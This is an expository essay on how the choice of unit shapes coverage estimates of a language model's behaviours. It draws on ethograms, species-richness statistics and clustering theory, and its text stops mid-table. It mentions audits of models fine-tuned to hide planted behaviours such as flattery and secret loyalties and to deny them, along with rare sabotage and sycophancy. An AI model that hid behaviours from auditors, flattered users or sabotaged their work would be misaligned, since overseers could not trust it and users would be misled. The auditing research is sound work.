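# What counts as one behaviour when counting a language model's behavioural repertoire

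## What a coverage figure counts

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, called the prompt, it generates a reply one token at a time. The model's behavioural repertoire is everything it is disposed to do across a stated range of situations, such as closing a bracket, answering in French, refusing a request or flattering the user. The repertoire results from training, and developers don't list it beforehand, so anyone who wants to know what it contains has to investigate. A coverage figure is an estimate of the share of the repertoire found so far.

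One such figure comes from interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer between prompt and prediction. A neuron is one slot in a layer and holds one of those numbers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for neuron communities, which are groups of neurons that are repeatedly important together across prompts. They then tested the communities on fresh prompts. Roughly, a community passed if switching it off changed the prediction a good deal and switching off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers changed it little. Communities of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts.

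The 10.3% is a share of ten million prompts, half drawn from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, the researchers examined only the model's prediction of the next token. The figure is therefore a usage-weighted coverage, the share of sampled cases covered by the units found. Count coverage, the number of units found divided by the total number of units, would require a complete list of the model's behaviours, which nobody has. The two measures can differ widely. When Shilov and colleagues had another language model sort some of the communities by function, grammar accounted for 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts those communities explained.

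### Four choices behind the count

To produce any coverage figure, researchers have to decide what an instance is, when two instances are the same behaviour, when a behaviour counts as found, and which situations to sample.

Shilov and colleagues count each predicted token as one instance. A study of conversation would more naturally count replies or whole exchanges, and a study of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) might count entire runs. If a model opens a 200-token reply with eight tokens of flattery, flattery makes up 4% of the output when counted by token and 100% when counted by reply. Some behaviours exist only at the larger scale. For example, a model may give way to a user over five turns of argument without producing any single token that looks odd.

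It is hard to decide whether two behaviours are the same, and papers on sycophancy draw the line differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines two behaviours: sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a user's false claim although it knows the right answer, and sycophantic praise, where it gives the user exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is correct. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) supports the split by observing that a model can agree without praising and praise without agreeing. But *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a single definition with three conditions: the user gives a cue such as a belief or a self-image, the model moves towards it, and the reply becomes less honest or accurate as a result. Groundless praise and a missing correction can both meet this definition, so they would count as one behaviour. Exaggerated praise that accompanies a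 correct and candid answer may not count at all.

The found criterion, the rule for crediting a method with a discovery, matters most in an audit, which is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models. The researchers used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to plant one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, in each model. They also trained the models not to admit to it. A language model acting as investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a classifier judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Allowing only one guess per run could not raise either figure and would probably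 lower both. The denominator is unusually clear because the researchers planted the behaviours themselves, but it leaves out everything else those models do.

Even a planted behaviour may not be counted if the model doesn't show it often enough. To get a clean test of its detection method, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen AuditBench models against thresholds fixed in advance. Each model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model did, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the detection method worked on all seven, but this doesn't show how it would have done on all thirteen. Shilov and colleagues report how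 coverage changes when they vary their own criterion. It falls from 10.3% to 8.7% when a single community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it has to account for twelve. A random baseline reaches 3% on the loosest version.

Planted behaviours differ in the situations where they appear. Flattery appears in ordinary replies, while a secret loyalty to some country may surface only when the conversation turns to the right subject. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their investigator's results when it had only ordinary chat with its results when it also had conversations that an automated tool had generated from 106 stock scenarios, many of them about opportunities for sabotage. On the same models, adding these conversations raised the number of runs in which the investigator identified excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number for a planted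 concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37.

### One flattering model, described five ways

A model might flatter users who state their profession. For example, when a woman mentions that she is a nurse and asks about her lease, the model begins its reply by praising her dedication and sharp eye for detail. Researchers could record this in an inventory of behaviours in at least five ways.

Researchers could sort a large set of prompts and replies by similarity and count each group of similar outputs as one behaviour. A compliment to a nurse would then be grouped with a compliment to a teacher, and perhaps with compliments to people who never mentioned a job.

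Or they could make the unit a trigger-response pair, which descends from B. F. Skinner's response classes in psychology. A trigger is a property of the input that changes how likely a response is. The claim would then be that stating a profession makes praise more likely, and testing it requires a comparison with the profession removed. Even a plausible trigger can have little effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when a user simply stated an opinion, but the difference between users who claimed to be beginners and those who claimed to be experts stayed within 4.4% for every model. That experiment measured agreement and varied the level of expertise, so it does not settle whether the nurse's profession makes praise more likely, but it is a reason to test for that effect.

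A persona is a character the model can take on, which shapes many of its responses at once. A description by persona attributes the compliment to an eager, ingratiating character who also agrees too readily and apologises too much. A description by goal treats the compliment as a means to an end, such as the user's approval. Unlike the other descriptions, it implies that the model would stop complimenting a user who dislikes compliments and try something else.

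Last, the unit could be a feature, which is a recurring pattern in the model's activations. One example is a dictionary item from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few such items. An inventory of features would list a pattern that is active when the model praises somebody, whatever prompted the praise. Circuits and neuron communities are also units inside the model.

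The number of behaviours in the example depends on how they are described. The compliments can be counted as one group. If the model flatters thirty professions, they can also be counted as thirty pairs of trigger and response, or as one pair if the trigger is "states a profession". They are also part of a persona and one of several routes to a goal, and the number of features they amount to depends on the dictionary. An auditor who has noticed only the compliment to the nurse has found one-thirtieth of the behaviours if each profession counts separately, but all of them if "states a profession" is the trigger, even though the model's replies are the same in both cases.

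### Ethograms

Researchers who study animal behaviour faced this problem long before anyone audited a language model. Their basic tool is the ethogram, which Hendrie (2017), in *Developing Skills*, describes as a set of detailed descriptions of a species' characteristic behaviour patterns. Stanford Medicine's *About Ethograms* distinguishes a species ethogram, which is a master list of all known behaviours of a species, from an experimental ethogram, which is a selection from that list, reorganised for one hypothesis. Researchers usually make experimental ethograms exclusive, so that whatever the animal does fits only one category, and exhaustive, so that everything it does fits some category. A list that is both exclusive and exhaustive is a partition, meaning that every case is in exactly one group.

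It is easy to make a list of behaviours exhaustive. Stanford Medicine explains that researchers normally do so by putting everything of no interest to the hypothesis into a category called "other", and Hendrie mentions "out-of-sight" as a further catch-all. An ethogram of the mouse with only the entries "asleep" and "other" is exhaustive. A catch-all would also give any inventory of model behaviours 100% coverage, so an exhaustive list is informative only to the extent that its catch-all is small. Researchers can try to check a list for completeness by plotting how quickly new behaviours turn up as observation goes on. *Using a behaviour discovery curve to predict optimal observation time* did this for 31 captive red pandas, each observed for 30 hours. The curve indicates how many more behaviours longer observation would yield, but not the total size of the repertoire.

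Exclusiveness is harder to achieve, because behaviour does not always come in separate pieces. In *Bridging Gaps in Panthera leo Ethograms*, Racciatti, Talló-Parra and colleagues (2026) had to classify lions that rest while touching one another. Some earlier researchers had classed this as social behaviour and others as resting. Racciatti and colleagues regard neither as wrong, but chose resting so that no case would fall under two headings. They also needed rules for counting instances. If a lion stops licking for more than five seconds and then starts again, it has licked twice. *Behavioural repertoires in moving crowds*, which applies the method to people, gives up exclusiveness in favour of completeness and treats this as the difference between an ethogram and a coding scheme.

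These choices depend on what behaviour is. Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009), in *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, found more than 25 definitions in the literature. They then asked members of three scientific societies concerned with behaviour about 20 examples and 13 general statements, and received 174 usable responses. No item produced a unanimous answer. Geese flying in a V came closest, with 99% calling it behaviour, while 48% said the same of a plant bending its leaves towards light. Respondents also disagreed with the published definitions, and 52% contradicted themselves. For example, 23 people said that only animals behave but also counted algae swimming towards nutrients as behaviour.

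Calhoun and El Hady (2023), in *Everyone knows what behavior is but they just don't agree on it*, later asked 455 academics from many disciplines 48 questions. On 43 of the questions, fewer than 80% gave the same answer, and "Can computer programs behave?" was among the most disputed. They found individuals more coherent than Levitis and colleagues had, since a person's answers to some questions helped to predict their answers to others. The coherence was modest, though, as the predictions were right only 63% of the time on average.

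Both surveys are more about what counts as behaviour than about how to divide it into units, but the definition affects which units can be counted. Levitis and colleagues propose a definition limited to the responses of whole living organisms, which would exclude language models. They also exclude internal information processing, contrary to the view of 80% of their respondents. If we applied that second exclusion to models, we would have to treat features and circuits as causes of behaviour rather than count them as behaviours.

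### Elephants and mice

People have listed animals' behaviours without settling what counts as one behaviour. ElephantVoices' *The Elephant Ethogram* has 322 behaviours of the African savanna elephant, and the full mouse list behind *Introducing the Mouse Species Ethogram* has roughly 100. These totals may not mean that elephants do about three times as many things as mice, though such inferences have some standing in the field. *The construction of a measure of behavioural complexity* cites a long-held proposal that the number of behaviours in an animal's repertoire indicates how complex its behaviour is.

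The elephant list draws on more than four decades of fieldwork and 18 terabytes of raw video, while the mouse list is a consensus of partial ethograms that others had already published. The total also depends on how behaviours are named. ElephantVoices' *The Science* explains that all behaviours of the same form were given one name, even where the meaning differs. An elephant that puts its trunk to another's mouth may be greeting it, reassuring it, asking for food or seeking an ally, but the list counts all of these as one behaviour. Naming behaviours by function would have produced a longer list from the same animals. Elsewhere ElephantVoices speaks of "some 500" elephant behaviours.

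Different compilers can list very different numbers of behaviours for the same species. In the 40 lion studies that Racciatti and colleagues reviewed, the number of behaviours per ethogram ranged from 4 to 107. Most of those lists were made for one research question and were not presented as complete, so the range overstates the disagreement among people who try to list everything. But the comprehensive list that Racciatti and colleagues then assembled has 83 entries, fewer than the longest list they had reviewed. They attribute most of the variation to differences in purpose and conclude that no single level of detail suits every study.

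A threefold gap between elephants and mice is therefore weak evidence that elephants have the larger repertoire. They may well have it, but to show this, researchers would have to apply one set of rules to both species and observe them with comparable effort. Comparisons within a single list are more reliable. ElephantVoices reports that the number of behaviours an elephant engages in rises with age in both sexes, and that females engage in a greater variety than males. The compilers admit that some entries are educated guesses, but the same 322 definitions apply to every elephant in the comparison.

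## How splitting and merging behaviours changes coverage

The denominator of a coverage figure is the number of behaviours on a list, and people who compile such lists differ in how finely they divide what they see. Simple arithmetic shows how much splitting or merging entries can change the figure.

Suppose researchers have a sample of cases, such as transcripts of a model's conversations, and a partition of it into K groups. Group i holds a share pᵢ of the cases, so the shares add up to 1. Its found flag fᵢ is 1 if the method under study has found the group and 0 if it has not. With Σ standing for the sum over all K groups, the two kinds of coverage are:

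count coverage = (1/K) × Σ fᵢ

usage-weighted coverage = Σ pᵢ fᵢ

Count coverage gives every group the weight 1/K, whether the group holds half the cases or only one. Usage-weighted coverage gives each group a weight equal to its share. Take 1,000 transcripts of four kinds:

| Kind | Transcripts | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | yes |
| B | 300 | yes |
| C | 150 | no |
| D | 50 | no |

The method has found two of the four kinds, so count coverage is 50%. Those two kinds account for 800 of the 1,000 transcripts, so usage-weighted coverage is 80%.

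Suppose that A is flattery and a colleague splits it into ten subtypes by the user's profession. If the method gets credit for all ten, it has found 11 of 13 entries and count coverage rises to 85%. If the colleague instead leaves A alone and splits D into ten subtypes, none of them found, the method has found 2 of 13 and count coverage drops to 15%. Count coverage changes in both cases even though nobody has run a new test or read another transcript. Usage-weighted coverage stays at 80%, because the same 800 transcripts still fall under behaviours the method has found.

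### Why usage-weighted coverage stays the same

This holds for every refinement in which the subtypes inherit the found flag of the group they came from. Let group i split into subtypes with shares pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on. Each case in the group goes into exactly one subtype, so these shares add up to pᵢ. If every subtype has the flag fᵢ, then together they contribute

pᵢ₁fᵢ + pᵢ₂fᵢ + … = (pᵢ₁ + pᵢ₂ + …) fᵢ = pᵢfᵢ

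which is what the group contributed before the split. The same is true of every other group, so the total does not change. Merging groups that have the same flag leaves it unchanged too, by the same argument in reverse.

Splitting can change count coverage, because the ten subtypes of A together have ten times the weight that A had. If a method has found F of K groups, splitting one found group into m subtypes raises its count coverage from F/K to (F + m − 1)/(K + m − 1), unless it was already 100%. Splitting an unfound group into m subtypes lowers it to F/(K + m − 1), unless it was already zero.

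Anyone who can split groups without limit can therefore obtain any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, provided there is at least one found and one unfound group. Let the target be a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers and a is the smaller. Choose a whole number t large enough that ta is at least the current number of found groups and t(b − a) is at least the current number of unfound groups. Splitting the found groups until there are ta of them, and the unfound groups until there are t(b − a), gives a count coverage of ta/(tb), or a/b. For example, to reach 99% from the four kinds above, take t = 2, split A and B into 198 subtypes in total, and leave C and D whole.

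A finite sample limits how far splitting can change count coverage, because each group needs at least one transcript. The 800 found transcripts can make at most 800 groups and the other 200 at most 200, so count coverage can range from 2/202, about 1%, to 800/802, about 99.8%. If every transcript is its own group, count coverage is 800/1,000, the same as usage-weighted coverage. Usage-weighted coverage in effect counts single cases, so it still depends on whether a case is a token, a reply or a whole conversation.

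Splitting doesn't change coverage if every kind is split into the same number of subtypes. Ten subtypes for each of the four kinds would give 20 found out of 40, which is still 50%. But real lists are rarely this even. *On the Estimation of Total Behavioral Repertories in Ants* (Wilson and Fagen, 1974) lists 27 behaviours of the workers of one small ant species. Ten concern brood care, with separate entries for licking eggs, larvae and pupae, while "forage" is a single entry. Uneven lists may also favour the method under test. Researchers usually know most about the behaviours they have already found, so they can name more subtypes of those, which raises count coverage.

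### When subtypes don't inherit the flag

Suppose someone looks more closely at A and discovers that the method had found only three of its ten subtypes, which hold 200 of its 500 transcripts. The found groups now hold 200 + 300 transcripts, so usage-weighted coverage falls from 80% to 50%. Count coverage is 4/13, or 31%. Coverage still depends on the choice of unit, even when weighted by usage.

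The earlier figure of 80% used a lenient criterion, under which finding part of A counted as finding all of it. Under that criterion, a finer partition can never raise usage-weighted coverage, because a coarse group contributes its full share once the method has found any of its subtypes, whereas separate subtypes contribute only the shares of those found. Under a strict criterion, which requires the method to find every subtype, a finer partition can never lower coverage. With the same discoveries, coverage of the four-kind list would then be 30% instead of 80%, because A would not count as found, and splitting A would raise it to 50%.

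Evaluators can easily adopt the lenient criterion without noticing. An auditor who has seen a model compliment only nurses may write "flatters users" in the report, and a judge may accept this as a match for flattery in general. Different methods miss different subtypes, so splitting or merging behaviours can also reverse how two methods rank on coverage.

### Rare behaviours

Missing a group lowers usage-weighted coverage by the group's share of usage. If a model sabotages its user's work in one conversation out of 10,000, a method that misses the sabotage loses a hundredth of a percentage point of coverage. It could miss a hundred behaviours of that frequency and still have 99% coverage.

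Studies of ants show that observers can miss behaviours even when sample coverage is very high. Sample coverage is usage-weighted coverage with every observed behaviour counted as found. Wilson and Fagen recorded 1,962 acts in 51 hours and estimated their sample coverage at 99.95%, but they also estimated that the workers had 29 behaviours, two more than they had seen. Herbers (1983), in *Social Organization in Leptothorax Ants*, watched three colonies of a related species and recorded 46 worker behaviours, with sample coverage above 99% for each colony. Yet some behaviours, such as carrying refuse, appeared in only one or two of the colonies. Behaviours missing from one colony's list were generally rare in the others, so they may have occurred there without being observed.

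A coverage figure also applies only to the situations in the sample. Wilson and Fagen watched ants in and around an undisturbed nest. They list invasion by another colony, flooding, overheating and moving to a new nest among the situations still to be studied. They do not consider this a serious drawback, since ants spend most of their lives inside the nest. But the 99.95% figure is of little use to someone who wants to know what ants do in an emergency. In *Quantifying tasks and roles in insect societies*, Villet (1991) treats such figures as valid only for the social and environmental conditions in which the observer collected the data.

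One remedy is to weight cases by the harm they do. If each transcript of kind D does 100 times as much harm as any other transcript, the total harm is 950 + 5,000 = 5,950 units, and the found kinds account for 800 of them. Harm-weighted coverage is therefore 13%, compared with 80% when weighted by usage. The invariance proof still applies, because the harm done by the subtypes adds up to the harm done by the group. Weights based on how similar the groups are work differently. Harm-weighting requires someone to assign the harms, and it still gives no weight to a behaviour that never appeared in the sample.

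### Estimating the share still unseen

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they needed it for breaking codes. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, the probability that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen, is

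number of singletons / sample size

where a singleton is a kind that has turned up exactly once.

This works because a case's kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if the case is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the rate at which cases in the sample are new relative to all the others, and the next case should be new at about the same rate.

In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States and grouped the responses by meaning. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three of the fifteen responses are singletons, so the estimated unseen share is 3/15, or 20%. If we merge Russia, Qatar and Iraq into one group, no singletons are left and the estimate is zero. If we instead treat each response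 as its own kind, perhaps because no two have quite the same wording, all fifteen are singletons and the estimate is 100%.

These estimates need not contradict one another, because the quantity they estimate changes with the partition. Vipulanandan and colleagues assume in their example that the six groups make up 79% of what the model would say, and that the other 21% consists of 21 further meanings with a probability of 1% each. If the merged group is "any other answer", it includes those 21 meanings, so the unseen share is zero and the estimate is correct. But if the merged group means only "Russia, Qatar or Iraq", the unseen share is still 21% and the estimate of zero is badly wrong. That error comes from choosing the group after looking at the sample, in a way that was bound to remove the singletons. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the rule for sameness in advance, but they still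 have to decide which rule to use.

More data doesn't settle the choice either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for N independent samples: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen share by no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, this bound is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples and half a point for a million. For 15 samples it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee holds for any partition fixed beforehand, so with enough samples researchers could estimate the unseen share accurately for both a coarse partition and a fine one, and get two very different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has to choose how to group responses when it adapts the estimate to models that may decline to answer, and it treats all "I don't know" responses as identical.

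Vipulanandan and colleagues address a different weakness. In a small sample, a few chance singletons can swing the estimate, so they move it towards 50% when singletons make up much of the sample. In their example, this changes the estimate from 20% to 20.4%, slightly closer to the assumed 21%. The correction does not help after the merger, because it shrinks the log-odds of the original estimate, and an estimate of zero has no finite log-odds.

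### Estimating the number of unseen kinds

Count coverage requires the number of unseen kinds, which is harder to estimate than their combined share. A common estimator is Chao1, which biologists use for species. In the bias-corrected form given by Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, it is

estimated total = kinds seen + F₁(F₁ − 1) / (2(F₂ + 1))

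where F₁ is the number of kinds seen once and F₂ the number seen twice. Applied to the fifteen responses about oil producers, it gives:

| How the responses are grouped | Kinds seen | Singletons | Unseen share (Good–Turing) | Estimated total (Chao1) | Estimated count coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons merged | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 100% |
| By country | 6 | 3 | 20% | 7 | 86% |
| Every response separate | 15 | 15 | 100% | 120 | 12.5% |

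The count coverage in the middle row is far off even under that row's own grouping. With 21 unseen meanings, the true total is 27 and the true count coverage is 22%. For the same grouping, Good–Turing estimated the unseen share to within a percentage point. Fifteen responses contain very little information about how many separate meanings make up that unseen fifth.

Deng and colleagues describe how a change of unit made Chao1 useless in microbial ecology. Ecologists identify bacteria in a sample by reading a gene. They used to group sequences that were at least 97% alike, but most now separate sequences that differ by a single letter. A sequence that then appears only once may well be a reading error, and the usual software deletes it. Chao1 depends on those one-off sequences, so Deng and colleagues call its results on such data meaningless and suggest going back to the 97% groups when using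 it. Chao1 would fail in the same way if someone sorted a model's outputs into groups and discarded every group with one member as noise, and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero for any model.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of estimate to what language models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, discarded answers they could not verify and grouped different names for the same theorem. They then used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how many more theorems would turn up in a hundred times as many answers. The number of theorems seen divided by the estimated total gives the estimated count coverage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems, or 59%. When Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and the like, estimated coverage fell to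 40% for GPT-4o but rose from 61% to 80% for DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model.

That comparison changes which items are in scope, but not how finely they are divided. Li and colleagues treat two theorems as the same if the same web page, such as a Wikipedia article, verifies both. If Wikipedia's editors split one article on a theorem and its variants into five, a model that had named each of the five once would go from one theorem seen five times to five theorems seen once each. The estimated number of unseen theorems would probably rise, even though the model's answers were the same.

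### Estimates in the study of animals

Robert Fagen and Robert Goldman brought such methods to catalogues of animal behaviour in the 1970s. They fitted a statistical distribution to the number of times an observer had seen each behaviour, then used it to estimate how many behaviours the observer had not seen. Wilson and Fagen used this method to estimate that their ants had 29 behaviours, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 35. They had observed 27 behaviours, which is 93% of the estimated total, with a range of 77% to 100% across the confidence interval.

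Wilson and Fagen acknowledge that the definition of an act is arbitrary and that another observer could easily split "foraging" into several acts. They regard this as a problem of language, which observers can solve by matching the entries in their lists. That works well if one list simply divides the other's entries more finely. The two counts still differ, but either observer can recompute the figure using the other's units. Matching works less well if one observer sorts acts by form and the other by function, because the entries then overlap only partly. Wilson and Fagen also expect serious conceptual problems in comparing very different species.

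AntWiki's *Ethogram Cole 1980* reports that the biologist B. J. Cole saw 31 behaviours in the minor workers of a mangrove ant and used the Fagen–Goldman method to estimate a total of 40, close to the 42 that Wilson had given for the same species. This is some evidence that trained observers divide behaviour in similar ways. But Cole's list shares entries such as "antennal tipping" and "lick wall of nest" with Wilson and Fagen's earlier list, so the agreement may come as much from a shared vocabulary as from the ants' behaviour.

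Even after researchers decide what counts as one behaviour, their estimates of the total can be poor. *How Reliable are the Methods for Estimating Repertoire Size?* (Botero, Mudge and colleagues, 2008) simulated birds with known numbers of song elements and six styles of singing. In five of the six styles, two popular estimation methods did no better on average than counting the elements heard so far. One set of estimates, based on the first 250 elements sung by a bird with a repertoire of 200, ranged from 41 to 490 depending on the order in which the bird sang them. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by drawing each response independently from a fixed set of prompts. The problem returns if they count successive turns of one conversation, or successive steps of one agent's run, as separate cases.

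## Grouping inputs and outputs that look alike

To calculate coverage or estimate how much is still unseen, researchers need a list of kinds of behaviour. They can have a program group similar transcripts, or they can write a catalogue of named kinds and assign each transcript to an entry. Grouping them by program requires a rule for how similar two transcripts must be, and writing a catalogue requires a rule for when to add an entry. Either rule sets the granularity of the list, which is how finely it divides the repertoire.

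### Grouping replies by program

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied a model's answers are when many different answers would do, as with "Tell me a riddle". It counts two replies as different if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. A program that compared replies by the words they share would instead count a paraphrase as a new behaviour.

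To apply this definition at scale, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by hand as equivalent or not. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier, a small language model that predicts the label for a pair, and the other 100 to test it. The classifier's prediction matched the human label on 79% of the test pairs, although an appendix gives its accuracy as 71%.

The program then goes through a model's replies to one prompt in order. The first reply starts a group. The program compares each later reply with a random member of each existing group, using the classifier to check whether the two are equivalent. The reply joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups after k replies is the model's score, distinctₖ. With ten replies per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and Claude 3 Opus 2.04, while Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model from Meta,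 averaged 6.74.

Classifier errors can change these numbers a good deal, because sorting ten replies takes many comparisons. Suppose the classifier is wrong about each pair with a probability of 21%, independently of the other pairs. If all ten replies are equivalent, the program should report one group, but it will do so only if the classifier matches each of the nine later replies correctly, which has a probability of 0.79⁹, or 12%. On average, it would report about 2.1 groups. If all ten replies are different, it would report an average of about 5.4 groups instead of ten, because every existing group gives a new reply another chance of a false match.

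The real classifier can't behave quite like this, since Llama-3.2-1B scored above 5.4. Its errors probably fall mostly on borderline pairs, which would distort the count less. Still, an average of 2.04 groups is weak evidence that a model has two answers rather than one.

The definition of "different" also depends on what the list is for. Suppose a model gives the villains in its stories names from one ethnic group. An auditor would want to record this, but the classifier has learned to ignore character names. An auditor could instead treat two replies as different if someone who had seen one would still learn something about the model from the other. This definition would require new labels and a new classifier, which would sort the same replies into different groups.

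Zhang and colleagues also group replies only within a single prompt. A behaviour such as flattery can appear in replies to thousands of prompts, and to count it once, researchers would have to compare replies to different prompts. Asking whether a second reply would benefit the user doesn't help much there, because someone who has read a riddle will nearly always benefit from an answer to a question about cars.

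### Similarity that doesn't carry over

In a partition, "in the same group" always carries over: if A is with B and B is with C, then A is with C. Similarity does not always carry over. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a dapple-grey filly, its suggestions included "Silver Mist", "Luna Mist" and "Luna Cascade". Suppose the classifier treats the two names with "Mist" as equivalent, and also the two names with "Luna", but not "Silver Mist" and "Luna Cascade". The number of groups then depends on the order in which the names arrive:

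| Position of "Luna Mist" | What happens | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Last | The other two names have already started separate groups, and "Luna Mist" joins the first | 2 |
| First or second | "Luna Mist" shares a group with one of the other names, and the program compares the third name with a random member of that group | 1 or 2, with equal probability |

If the order is random, the program reports one group a third of the time and two groups otherwise, even though the replies and the classifier's answers about each pair do not change.

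A long chain of replies, each similar to the next, can run from effusive praise through warm thanks to ordinary politeness. If a reply can join a group by resembling any one member, the whole chain may count as one behaviour. Requiring it to resemble every member splits the chain, but doesn't determine where.

In *MemBubble*, a study of how an assistant's memory of earlier conversations narrows its answers, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose the stricter rule, which requires every pair in a group to be equivalent. They have a language model sort all ten replies at once, so the result no longer depends on comparing replies one by one as they arrive. But the rule can still allow different numbers of groups. If A is equivalent to B, B to C, and C to D, but no other pair is equivalent, the four replies can form two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}. They can also form three, {A}, {B, C} and {D}, and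 no two of these can merge without breaking the rule.

The number of groups also gives no information about their sizes. Tan and colleagues therefore report a second measure, class entropy. If pⱼ is the share of replies in group j, then

class entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Ten replies split 7, 1, 1, 1 and ten replies split 3, 3, 2, 2 both make four groups, but the entropy is 1.36 bits in the first case and 1.97 in the second. Entropy still depends on the partition, but it is less sensitive than distinctₖ to the splitting of rare groups. Splitting a group with share p into m equal parts raises distinctₖ by m − 1 regardless of p, but raises entropy by p log₂ m.

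Comparing results from one fixed procedure can be informative even if the number of groups has no absolute meaning. Across six models and five ways of storing memories, Tan and colleagues found that memory lowered distinctₖ by 25.0% on average and entropy by 34.1%. A different judge would probably have given different totals with and without memory, but a gap that large would reverse only if the judge treated the two conditions quite differently.

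### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might hope that a better algorithm would settle how many groups there are. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) that this hope has limits. Clustering means sorting items into groups by the distances between them. Kleinberg considered methods that take the distances between two or more items and return a partition, and he proposed three conditions that such a method might be expected to meet:

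- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition of the items, there are some distances that produce it.
- Consistency: if no two items in the same group move further apart, and no two items in different groups move closer together, the partition doesn't change.

No method can meet all three. If one did, richness would require it to put every item in its own group for some set of distances, D. Consistency would require it to keep the items separate if any of the distances in D increased, because every pair is already in different groups. We can multiply any other set of distances by a number large enough to make each distance at least as large as its counterpart in D. The method would then have to put every item in its own group, and scale invariance means it must have done so before the multiplication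 too. It would therefore return the same partition whatever the distances are, which contradicts richness.

Any two of the conditions can hold together. Kleinberg gave three examples, which all link nearby items and treat everything connected by links as one group. A method that links items closer than a fixed cut-off violates only scale invariance. A method that links the closest pairs first and stops at a preset number of groups violates only richness. A method that links items closer than a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency.

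Setting the number of groups in advance doesn't work for counting behaviours, because the researcher is then choosing the count. A fixed cut-off is easier to justify if people have chosen it for a reason. In NoveltyBench, the cut-off comes from human labels, which train a classifier to recognise equivalent outputs. The number of groups then depends on those labels, which is acceptable as long as anyone who uses the count knows what the labellers meant by "equivalent".

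Consistency is also open to doubt. Suppose a group contains compliments to nurses and compliments to teachers. After further training, the compliments within each set become almost identical, but the two sets stay as far apart as before. Many people would now see two groups, but consistency requires the method to keep reporting one.

The theorem rules out any method that uses only distances, meets all three conditions and returns the number of behaviours. It does not show that every grouping is arbitrary. If a model's replies fall into a few tight clumps with wide gaps between them, most sensible methods will find the same clumps. The theorem also does not explain the trouble with the filly's name, which arises because the classifier's answers about pairs are inconsistent with one another. And it does not apply directly to people who write catalogues, since they can use the transcripts' meaning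 as well as the distances between them.

### More failures or more kinds of failure?

The number of groups also depends on how many cases go in. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for questions a model gets wrong and sorts the failures into kinds. It starts from questions in five benchmarks, and another language model writes new ones, using tools such as web search to check the answers. One part of the search looks for new topics, and the other makes close variants of earlier questions, for example by substituting a different name.

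Huang and colleagues grouped failures by both the question and the error. Grouping by the question alone would mostly sort failures by topic, so the same arithmetic slip would count as a chemistry failure in one place and a finance failure in another. They had a language model describe each error, then converted the question and the description together into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A clustering program called HDBSCAN then looked for dense regions. It leaves out isolated cases as noise, so its clusters do not cover all the failures. For five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of failures were left out.

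Across 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues infer that models with higher error rates tend to fail in more diverse ways, and that the number of clusters reflects this diversity and is not an artefact of the search.

There is a simpler explanation to rule out first. Each model went through 500 rounds of the search, so a model with a higher error rate supplied more failures to cluster. The figures for four of the models show how this might matter. The error rates here are averages over the five benchmarks, and the number of clustered failures is the number of clusters times their average size:

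| Model | Error rate | Clustered failures | Clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 108 | 10 | 10.80 |
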